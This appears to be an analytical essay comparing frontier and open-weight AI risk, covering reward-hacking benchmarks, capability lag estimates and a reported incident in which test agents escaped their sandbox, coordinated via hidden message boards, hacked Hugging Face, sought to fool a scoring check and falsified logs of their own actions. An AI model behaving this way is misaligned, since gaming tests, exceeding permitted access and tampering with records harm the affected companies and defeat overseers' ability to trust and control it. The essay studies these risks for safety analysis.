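- Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek chains of tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with the code that evaluates the work.
- Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, used programming problems and looked for cheating with hidden tests, AI judges and a check for edited test files. The AI judges worked well in clear cases.
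- Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, planted known cheats inside the tasks, so that a program could tell with certainty when a model had used one.

A model could easily score 5% on one of these tests and 30% on another without behaving any differently. NIST, the US standards agency, gives a similar warning about cheating it found in its own earlier evaluations, where the set of models and the number of attempts varied between benchmarks. It presents its figures as a count of what its current tool detected, not as an absolute claim about any model.

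Experiments that train open-weight models to cheat have also produced mixed results. *Investigating reward hacking*, by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, used about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Alibaba's Qwen 3 models learned to cheat very slowly unless the prompt explicitly asked them to look for exploits. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models went from cheating on one problem to cheating on others much more readily. A test of one family of open-weight models is therefore weak evidence about another.

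In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b in coding environments that rewarded cheating. Both models learned to cheat reliably and kept doing it in new environments built quite differently. The trained gpt-oss-120b often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. Neither model became egregiously misaligned, which is mildly reassuring because Anthropic reported in August that models which learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misalignment. Together, the two results show that learning to cheat doesn't always lead to worse misalignment, but they don't yet show what determines whether it does.

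A cheating rate measured on release day is weak evidence about the versions that other people later fine-tune, and those versions may go untested.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI describes the model as highly capable and comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

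The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must attack a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. OpenAI wanted to learn what its models could do, so it ran the tests without the safeguards it uses for customers. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks have no solution of the intended kind, and 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models.

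OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but during training in May, agents discovered that they could leave messages for each other in a shared internal system. One of the company's teams noticed some of this late that month. The people who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't know what it meant. Their repairs happened to erase the messages, testing resumed, and within days the agents had set up a new message board.

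*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what followed. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt carried out the investigation at OpenAI's offices for METR and Redwood Research. Roughly 1,200 agents used the board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up work, gave each other assignments and sometimes sacrificed their own tasks to get information for the group. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the attackers were instances of the unreleased model, and most or all of the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol.

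Within hours the agents had found a way to produce the hidden text for any task without solving it. But they believed that a second check would examine how they had obtained the text, so they started looking for ways to fool that check. Wijk and colleagues think the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on a search for solutions. The second check didn't exist in OpenAI's version of the test, and the effort did not improve the agents' scores.

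The agents generally recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical. Of 533 agents already active on the board when it began, more than 90% joined anyway, though a few declined and said why. At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' data showed clear interest in tampering with records of their own actions, and about 7% falsified some entries, apparently as small experiments.

The damage was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with the site's public models. The agents also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters on 19 July, the day a security alert led the company to investigate.

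The details may not be fully reliable. Wijk and colleagues had six days on site and far more text than three people could read, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack. They found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

### A warning about the frontier, or an accident

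Logan Graham, who runs the team at Anthropic that looks for dangerous capabilities, told his staff to remember the moment as "the first true AI safety incident", according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). On this reading, the incident is what we would expect if risk is concentrated in frontier models, because loss of control began inside a leading company with a model the public had never seen. Leech and Fraser (2026), in *Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack*, call the attack the most severe example of misalignment so far. They report that about two-thirds of the agents that newly joined the attack showed a general interest in acquiring infrastructure and credentials, beyond what their task needed. People have long worried that AI systems would seek power because it is useful for almost any goal.

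A less alarming reading of the same facts is that this was an industrial accident. OpenAI gave very persistent agents impossible tasks, left a route open between them, turned down the safeguards and missed several warnings. The agents never had a plan beyond passing a test. They also kept some limits. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a dataset, another refused on ethical grounds. Leech and Fraser themselves say the incident is consistent with the idea that egregious misalignment currently depends on context and that triggers such as impossible tasks bring it out.

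Both readings can be right about different factors in the risk. The incident is hard to interpret as evidence about propensity. The 95% share doesn't show that the unreleased model was more inclined to attack than GPT-5.6 Sol, since it also depends on how many agents of each kind OpenAI launched. The evidence about ability is much clearer. Weaker agents pursuing the same goal just as persistently would have got stuck at the first barrier, but these found several previously unknown security flaws, combined them and coordinated hundreds of copies. That ability turned an ordinary tendency to cheat on tests into a serious break-in at another company.

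That supports the first premise of the concentration claim, but it is less reassuring about models that trail by some months. OpenAI expects that many other models, "including open-source ones, will soon reach comparable capabilities". If the incident was an accident that needed a capable model, a bad set-up and poor supervision, then publishing such a model's weights gives everyone the first, and the other two are easy to supply. Money is more of an obstacle. Leech and Fraser estimate that the hack might have cost $150,000 to $1 million at consumer prices, which is too much for most hobbyists but not for a medium-sized company.

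OpenAI later built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. It found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of production ChatGPT. OpenAI also found that its existing monitor for chains of thought would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach if anyone had been running it on these tests.

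None of those protections are part of the weights, so people who download an open-weight model may run it without them. The same weights could therefore do something dangerous a hundred times as often without the protections as with them. The protections make a closed model safer in public use, but a frontier model may be most dangerous in its own developer's test environment, where staff have turned them off to see what it can do.

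### Which incidents become known

Companies other than OpenAI have had such problems too. Ward counts at least three AI developers where similar behaviour had reached real systems by the summer, and Wijk and colleagues mention that agents from other companies have also improvised message boards. In AISI's testing, a model was given an exercise that the institute had accidentally made impossible, and it wrote and ran code on an outside service on the open internet.

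Open-weight agents may cause more incidents like these than the known cases suggest, because their involvement can be harder to trace. When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack but not which model it was, and it thought the model might be open-weight. OpenAI resolved the question by connecting the attack to its own records on 20 July, and said so publicly the next day. If the agents had been running an open-weight model on rented servers, there might have been no company with records to check. The case could have remained unsolved, or investigators might have assumed that a criminal had directed the whole attack.

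Closed developers also have more chances to discover incidents. They run tens of thousands of agents on tests designed to push models to their limits, and they employ people to look for problems. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) pointed out that the Hugging Face breach happened during safety testing. Few users of open-weight models test on a similar scale, so they may both have and notice fewer accidents of this kind.

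There is also some bias in the other direction, because a closed company can keep quiet about what happens on its own machines and controls what outsiders see when it lets them in. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to examine only a limited period, which left out the later break-in to its own systems. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from their report, though the investigators say this removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. Wijk and colleagues admit they considered whether a harsh report would discourage other companies from inviting investigators. This incident became public partly because it had an outside victim, and an incident that stayed inside the company might not have become public.

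Public reports aren't enough to determine how the two biases balance. Controlled tests are better for comparing open-weight and closed models, because the tester chooses which models to run and sees every result.

### When the model suspects a test

Tests have their own weakness because a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, AISI (2026) found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. AISI concluded more generally that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.2 said it suspected it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, and said that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Mowshowitz (2026) discusses similar signs in OpenAI's latest model in *GPT-6.2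 Astra and Sol*.

The 96% figure measures how often the model raised the possibility that it was being tested, not how sure it was or whether it behaved better as a result. The figure would be more informative alongside the rate in ordinary use. If the model raises the possibility almost as often in real tasks, it isn't distinguishing them from tests, and its good behaviour might well carry over. If it does so in only 5% of real tasks, there is much more reason to distrust its test results.

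The most capable models are probably the best at detecting tests, so their low cheating rates may be the least reliable figures in a comparison with open-weight models. Suppose a frontier model cheats in 1% of tests but 10% of real tasks, while a trailing model doesn't detect tests and cheats in 20% of both. The published rates would make the trailing model look 20 times as likely to cheat, when it was only twice as likely to do so in real tasks. The first premise would then be better supported than Gray Swan's table suggests, because the frontier model's lower propensity to cheat would do much less to offset the risk from its greater ability.

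However, a model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always behave better. The agents that broke into another company, Hugging Face, had correctly identified that they were in a test, and they attacked because they were focused on how it would score them. Tests could overstate how often models like these would misbehave in everyday work, which usually isn't scored.

Researchers therefore need to know what a model does when it suspects a test, as well as how often it suspects one. Anyone can investigate this in an open-weight model by running the same task with and without the clues that reveal a test, and by examining the model's internal workings as it decides what to do. With an unreleased model like the one OpenAI was testing in July, outsiders depend on the company for access. Wijk and colleagues couldn't query that model at all because OpenAI had blocked access to it after the incident.

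## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Estimates from 2026 put the best open-weight models two to ten months behind the best closed ones. Some of that spread is real, because the estimates cover different models and abilities, but much of it comes from how researchers converted test scores into months.

### Turning scores into months

A researcher can measure the lag by choosing a test, or an index that combines many tests, and finding the time between a closed model first reaching a given score and an open-weight model matching it.

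*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The index puts models from different years on a common scale. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337 on it. Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, 64 days after the release of Claude Fable 5.1, the first publicly available closed model at that level.

By 3 December the lag was 93 days. Neither model had changed, but the best open-weight score was 29 days older. A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out, and then it drops. If a new open-weight leader arrived every three months, each one two months behind on arrival, the lag would swing between two and five months and average three and a half. So a lag measured at release will usually look shorter than one averaged over a period, even if both researchers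 agree about every model.

The release date is also ambiguous. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that Moonshot launched the model on its own service on 23 October and promised the weights for 4 November. Using the launch date would cut the lag to 52 days. For misalignment, the date the weights are released seems the better choice, because Moonshot could still have switched the model off before then.

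Each of these figures gives the age of the closed model that today's best open-weight model can match. The concentration claim depends on a forecast of how long an open-weight model will take to catch up if a closed model reaches a dangerous level today. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led the Progress Index with a score of 368, and no open-weight model had come close enough to count as matching it, so its lead time was still growing.

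Past gaps are the obvious guide to future ones, but the trend they show depends on how researchers date them. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek's R1 matched it on several tests when it came out 130 days later, on 20 January 2025. This gap could be recorded under September or January. Using the earlier date addresses the more interesting question of how long a new closed model's lead will last, but it makes recent averages too low, because only the shortest of the gaps that opened this autumn have had time to close. Using the later date avoids this bias, and most of the estimates below do something similar.

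In July this year, AISI found that two open-weight models had roughly matched the hacking ability of closed models from November to February. But in April, two newer closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever recorded. AISI warned that it couldn't predict from its July result whether open-weight models would make similar jumps.

In September 2026, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai's new open-weight model could build complete software exploits on its own. About five months earlier, Anthropic, where they work, had announced Mythos Preview as the first model with this ability. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison, and a model can have "strong capabilities" of the same kind without matching Mythos Preview's scores. Still,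 five months is close to the lag one would have predicted from the backward-looking figures.

### How CAISI calculates ability

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates AI models, publishes the most explicit method for measuring this gap. The method is based on item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. The theory uses exam results to estimate the students' ability and the questions' difficulty together. CAISI treats models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions.

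Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is the logistic function of ability minus difficulty:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

If ability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. The formula is easier to use in terms of odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

odds = P / (1 − P) = e^(θ − δ)

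A given increase in ability therefore multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every task. CAISI fits model abilities and task difficulties to the results of all the models, then scales ability so that each 200-point increase triples the odds.

In its May evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) put GPT-5.5 at 1260 and DeepSeek's model at 800. The difference is 460 points, or 2.3 steps of 200:

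3^(460/200) = 3^2.3 ≈ 12.5

GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 12.5 times DeepSeek's. If DeepSeek solves a task half the time (odds of 1 to 1), GPT-5.5's odds are 12.5 to 1, so it solves the task about 93% of the time (12.5/13.5). CAISI later described the scale as 400 points for a tenfold increase in odds, which makes the factor about 14 but leaves the success rate at about 93%. Each score's 28-point margin of error alone could put the factor anywhere from about 10 to 16.

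The same difference in ability produces a much smaller gap in scores on easy tasks than on hard ones. GPT-5.5 should succeed about 99% of the time on tasks where DeepSeek succeeds 90% of the time, and 58% of the time on tasks where DeepSeek succeeds 10% of the time. Two models of different ability can therefore get similar scores on an easy test. DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one set of high-school competition problems, but on PortBench, a non-public CAISI test in which a model rewrites software in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek 44%.

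CAISI converted the score into a lag by comparing DeepSeek V4 Pro with earlier American models, and found that it performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months older. The 460-point gap and the eight-month lag measure the same difference, but they don't have to change together. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and came out less than three months before GPT-5.5, so more than half of the 460-point gap is between those two closed models. A jump like that puts open-weight models much further behind in ability, but their lag in months doesn't immediately change.

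CAISI's method gives each model a single ability score, averaged with equal weight over hacking, software engineering, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. The average can hide an unusual strength or weakness in one of these areas.

CAISI compares American models with Chinese ones, so Amazon's open-weight model would count on the American side and a closed model from Alibaba on the Chinese side. In May the leading American model was closed and the strongest Chinese model that CAISI had evaluated was open-weight, so its figure also works as an estimate of the gap between closed and open-weight models. It would no longer work as one if a Chinese company kept its best model private, or if an American company published the weights of the world's best model.

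### The main estimates

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines scores on many benchmarks into a general index. In October 2025 it found that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by about three months on average since the start of 2023. In May 2026 it found a lag of four months for the year so far. Barry later applied the same kind of index to hacking in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

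Another analysis, from May 2026, measured the lag on 17 separate benchmarks instead of using a combined index. It set thresholds roughly five percentage points apart on each benchmark and recorded the time between the first closed model reaching each threshold and the first open-weight model doing so. This gave about 110 measurements, which the analysis split by whether the test questions were public.

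CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) compared that model, released in June, to GPT-5.2 from December in general ability and to Claude Opus 4.6 from February in hacking.

| Date | Source | Scale and models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General index, average since January 2023 | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI | Five fields, DeepSeek V4 Pro against US models | About 8 months |
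| May 2026 | Analysis of 17 benchmarks | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| May 2026 | Analysis of 17 benchmarks | Private tests | 8–10 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | General ability, GLM-5.2 against US models | About 6 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 against US models | About 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months (6–10 in 2025) |
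| October 2026 | Barry | Hacking index, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Progress Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Progress Index, Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

The table's figures don't establish a trend from top to bottom. Epoch AI's two general figures, for example, differ by only a month, cover periods of very different length and come from different calculations. The second also falls well within the first's 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months.

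### Public tests flatter open-weight models

Estimates of the lag differ most between public and private tests, with private tests showing a longer lag. When test questions are on the internet, developers can train on them, deliberately or by accident, or train heavily on similar ones instead. Closed developers can do this too, so the difference suggests that open-weight developers do it more, or gain more from it.

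DeepSeek V4 Pro is the clearest example of an open-weight model that trails closed ones by more on outside tests than on its developer's. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, it was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were roughly two months old. On CAISI's tests, it was eight months behind. CAISI committed to its tests in advance, so it couldn't have picked them to make DeepSeek look bad. Z.ai similarly placed GLM-5.2's coding between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

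Epoch AI's furniture test is harder to prepare for. Models must reason about 60 photographs from the assembly of three pieces of IKEA furniture. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects the group's studies of the subject, reports that open-weight models trail closed ones by about seven months on this test.

But training on the tests may not explain the whole difference. People who run private tests don't want to send their questions to a Chinese developer, so they often use open-weight models through other hosting companies that promise not to keep the data. Software bugs or money-saving shortcuts at these companies sometimes lower a model's scores. Closed developers have also had some access to a few "private" tests. OpenAI has had access to part of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and the abstract-reasoning tests in the ARC-AGI series have passed through closed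 developers' services each time someone tested their models. Either problem would make open-weight models look further behind than they are.

CAISI's results suggest that bad hosting isn't the main explanation. CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own cloud servers, checked that it could reproduce some of the developers' published scores, and still found an eight-month lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The private-test figure is probably more accurate for unfamiliar work, though the top of the 8–10 month range may be somewhat too high.

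### What counts as a match

Test scores are noisy, so researchers have to decide how close an open-weight model must come before it has caught up. Epoch AI used a lenient standard in its May estimate. It recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open-weight model as caught up with a leading model if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open-weight model then available and looked for the latest date when it would have been level with the leading model by this standard.

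That rule counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it is plausibly as good as the closed one. If Epoch AI required its best estimate of the open-weight model's capability to be strictly higher, the average lag would be six months instead of four. This may be too strict, since an equally good model could fall slightly short by chance. But changing the rule alone increased the estimated lag by half, which is as much as most of the differences between research groups' estimates.

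Even for a single model, the estimated gap can depend heavily on the method. Epoch AI rated Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, level on its index with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini that September. Raschka, using the Progress Index and an exact match, estimated that the Llama model was 71 days behind on the day of its release.

The analysis of 17 benchmarks has a related problem. The first model to cross a threshold often does so partly by luck, and researchers usually test more closed models than open-weight ones. This gives closed models more chances at a lucky early crossing, which lengthens the measured lag. Many benchmarks also lack results for important models, so someone has to judge whether a missing model would have crossed first. Claude Opus 4.7 made most of these judgements in that analysis, and its human users overruled some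 that they found too cautious.

The lag generally looks longer when open-weight models are missing from the data. In October 2025 Epoch AI didn't have enough results to score OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b or MiniMax-M2, and it noted that the gap then probably appeared larger than it was.

### Long tasks and cheap models

AISI's hacking tests show that the lag can depend on how long a model has to work. Each short test checks a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what a program does without its source code. AISI used 70 short tests and allowed five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months earlier at every level of difficulty, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier.

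The long tests are simulated company networks. In one called The Last Ones, a model has to complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which left it about level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been at the frontier of hacking. V4-Pro was therefore more than seven months behind on long attacks, and AISI's headline range of four to seven months slightly understates its lag.

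AISI treats the long tests as weaker evidence because it has few of them. It is also unclear from a stalled run whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. The second possibility matters more for loss of control, because an escaped model would have to stay organised for days or weeks, and a model can be good at every step without being able to do that.

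AISI gave the models it compared the same limit on how much text they could process, although the open-weight ones were much cheaper to run. On tasks that both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. Someone could run DeepSeek's model about 45 times for the price of one Opus 4.5 run. If the cheaper model succeeded in one run out of ten, and the runs were independent, it would succeed at least once in 45 runs about 99% of the time. Real attempts aren't that independent, and failed break-ins can alert the defenders. Even so, on any task where success is easy to recognise, open-weight models should trail by less when compared at equal cost than when compared at the same text limit.

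Other details of a test's set-up matter less, but they mostly lower open-weight models' scores. GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on mathematics when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends. AISI made no special effort to elicit the best performance from the open-weight models it tested and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Better elicitation after release could raise their scores further.

Some open-weight models are too large to run on a home computer. Kimi K3, which Moonshot published in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters and needs a rack of expensive chips. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. A hobbyist working at home might therefore be up to a year behind, while a company or criminal group with rented servers would be only as far behind as the best open-weight model.

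### Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Most of the estimates from private tests and long tasks predate Moonshot's two latest models, which came unusually close to the frontier. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* called K3 the closest an open model had been since DeepSeek R1, and reported that it came third on the Intelligence Index, another Artificial Analysis ranking. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) reviewed the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself had published. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12.

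In hacking, however, K3 was well behind the leading American models. The British and American institutes tested it together in July, shortly before its weights came out. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. In ExploitBench, a model gets a known flaw in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs and has to build the most powerful attack it can. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026) in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. In the other test, The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the leading American models reached between steps 28 and 29.

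Average scores don't show how often a model achieves the most serious results. On ExploitBench, the most serious result is being able to run any program on the target. The best models achieved this in about 20 of the 41 tasks, and K3 in none. K3's lag on that measure had not yet ended, so it could not be given in months. In The Last Ones, however, K3 completed the entire attack in one of its ten attempts, compared with six or seven out of ten for the best closed models. Anyone who needs only one success might call that catching up.

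UK AISI and CAISI called the assessment preliminary and ran fewer tests than usual because of how Moonshot hosted the model. K3's overall hacking score came from ExploitBench alone, and all 41 of its tasks concern the same piece of software. The score is decent evidence that K3 was well behind at one difficult skill, but it isn't enough to estimate the lag in months, and the institutes didn't give an estimate.

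Kimi K3.1 Pro's standing varies noticeably with the index used. At its launch, Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about new models, noted that it scored 55 on the Intelligence Index. That put it ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both at 53, and behind only Claude Opus 5.5, at 58. On the Progress Index it was level with Fable 5.1. By 4 December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put it 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on the Intelligence Index. Claude Fable 5.2 had come out in between, and Artificial Analysis sometimes changes the tests in that index, so either could explain the drop.

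Amazon's Ergo was much further behind, by 175 days, when its weights came out on 1 December. Raschka estimates that the leading American open-weight model is about three months behind the leading Chinese one. "The open-weight lag" therefore describes only the best open-weight model, and at present it depends heavily on Moonshot.

These results suggest that open-weight models currently trail closed ones by about two to four months on broad indexes and roughly six to nine months on long or unfamiliar work. The second range is less certain because it is based mainly on models older than K3.1 Pro. It is also more relevant to loss of control, since an escaped model would face problems that no developer had turned into a benchmark.

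### The frontier inside the companies

These lags mostly describe how far open-weight models trail publicly released models, not the models companies use internally. Epoch AI warns that its estimate may be too short because leading companies don't always release their most capable models. If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and an open-weight model matches it three months after release, the lag is three months measured from release but six measured from first internal use.

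Limited releases fall between public and unreleased models. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April but gave access only to selected defenders of important software. CAISI included the model in its July comparison, but a researcher who counts only publicly available models would leave it out. The two could disagree for months about who led the frontier.

The most capable unreleased models matter most to the claim that risk is concentrated at the frontier, because dangerous behaviour can appear in them first, as it did in the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The true lag is longer than the published figures by however long companies hold their models back, which outsiders seldom know. But open-weight developers also have unreleased models. An accident could happen while Moonshot is testing a model, before it releases the weights, so the lag for that kind of accident is shorter than the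 lag measured to the release date.

### Abilities that nobody has timed

General capability indexes mostly cover mathematics, science, programming and reasoning. They don't measure autonomous replication and adaptation, or whether a model could sabotage work without a reviewer noticing. Hacking tests are more relevant, since an escaping model might well have to break into something, but they cover only some of the skills it would need.

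METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time, is another useful substitute. METR estimated a horizon of a little under an hour for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025. That was about the same as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released more than eight months earlier. The average lag on Epoch AI's general index was three months at about that time, so this single comparison fits the pattern of longer lags on longer tasks. The comparison is more than a year old, and Moonshot has released several much stronger models since.

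The lag on loss-of-control abilities could be closer to three months or to nine, depending on what drives those abilities. If they improve with general intelligence, the broad indexes are a reasonable guide. If they depend on practice at long, messy jobs, closed developers may have a larger lead, because they have more business customers and can learn from how their agents fail. The lag may also differ between abilities. An open-weight model could be nine months behind at running a long operation but only three months behind at planning a deception without writing it down. Well before such a model could do much on its own, developers would lose the warning they get from reading its reasoning.

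## Whether the gap will last

A lag of some months helps only if it still exists when models become dangerous. The easiest forecast extends a past trend, but the result depends heavily on which trend one picks.

In June, Dborin (2026), a founder of the AI vendor Doubleword, extrapolated open-weight models' lag on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*. The lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and a straight line through the data reached zero on 3 December. He presented the date half as a joke, because he had repeated the calculation for 18 of Artificial Analysis's measures and found that their average lag had stayed almost flat at just under five months. The lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, but on most of the other measures it had grown moderately.

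On 3 December, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days. He used a different index, so his figure doesn't test the forecast directly. But on 4 December, the best open-weight model was still 11 to 12 points below the top closed models on the Intelligence Index itself. The flat average was almost two months longer than Raschka's figure, but it was closer than the falling line.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, think the gap moves in cycles, widening when a closed developer makes an advance and closing as others work out what it did. They measured how long open-weight models took to match the first closed model of each era. This took 8.5 months for reasoning models. In the current era of agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era, but three eras are little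 evidence for such a trend, and six months is more than half of 8.5. They also measure only the time taken to match the first closed model of an era, which the leading developers have usually improved on by then.

### Why some scores converge

After Kimi K3's launch in July, scaling01 fitted trends to the scores of American and Chinese models on two indexes. If those trends continued, the Chinese models would overtake the American ones in late 2027 on the Intelligence Index, which runs from 0 to 100, but would never catch up on Epoch AI's index, which has no upper limit.

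Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, explain how both can happen. They compare a frontier developer, whose spending on training grows exponentially, with a developer on a fixed budget. Cheaper chips and better algorithms help both, so the effective compute of each (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) keeps growing. After t years, the gap between their scores is:

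gap = P(b^t × C₀) − P(a^t × C₀)

The fixed-budget developer and the frontier developer both start with effective compute C₀. The fixed-budget developer's effective compute grows by a factor of a each year, and the frontier developer's by a larger factor, b. P is the score that a given amount of effective compute produces.

If the score has a ceiling, the gap must eventually shrink to zero, because both developers approach the same limit. If the score rises with the logarithm of effective compute, the gap grows forever in proportion to t × log(b/a), where t is time in years and b and a are the factors by which the faster and slower developers' effective compute multiplies each year. The dividing line between these outcomes is a score that grows as log(log C), where C is effective compute. If the score grows more slowly than that, and regularly enough, the gap still shrinks to zero even without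 a ceiling.

Both kinds of measure can describe the same two models. The paper's constants are a = 3.8 and b = 11.4, with the two developers level at GPT-4's release in March 2023 and the frontier time horizon doubling every seven months. They give these results:

| | Spring 2027 | Spring 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on one-hour tasks, frontier | 89% | 99.8% |
| Success on one-hour tasks, fixed budget | 56% | 92% |
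| Time horizon, frontier | 11 hours | 1,325 hours |
| Time horizon, fixed budget | 1.3 hours | 18 hours |

The difference in success rates shrinks from 33 percentage points to 7, while the difference in time horizons grows from about 10 hours to about 1,300. These numbers are illustrations, not forecasts. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, already had a horizon of about 12 hours. Companies like Moonshot also don't have fixed budgets.

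An engineer who checks an agent's work every hour would eventually notice little difference between a frontier model and a trailing open-weight one, but an engineer who wants to leave the agent alone for as long as possible would notice a growing difference. An escaped AI would be more like the second case, since it would have to work alone for a long time. But breaking into a badly protected hospital network takes a roughly fixed amount of skill, so open-weight models should eventually do it about as well as frontier models.

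Fogelson and colleagues apply the same reasoning to misalignment. The expected harm may have no upper limit, even though the rate at which a model misbehaves cannot exceed 100%.

A measure without a ceiling can still produce a poor forecast. scaling01 used the trend on Epoch AI's index to predict that Chinese models would reach the level of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it. They may already have reached it, since scaling01 rated Claude Fable 5 about level with Mythos Preview, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, matched the newer Fable 5.1 on the Progress Index at release. That would make the gap about seven months, although this comparison across two indexes is crude.

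### How much distillation helps

Distillation is the most disputed of the forces that narrow the gap. In a statement that Anthropic published in July 2026, Dario Amodei argued that distillation takes much less computing power than training a model from scratch, so Chinese companies can build better models than their chips would otherwise allow. He thinks it can bring the best Chinese models to within a few months of the best American ones, but not level with them or past them, because stronger models need more computing power and China can't make enough advanced chips to build more powerful models than the US without American chips. His argument is about Chinese models in general, but it covers the strongest open-weight models because they are Chinese.

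Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument. Distillation helps competitors sell cheap substitutes for its models, and the chip limits that Amodei supports would hold back the same competitors. He denies wanting to protect the business and points out that he opposes banning American companies from using Chinese models, even though such a ban would protect it.

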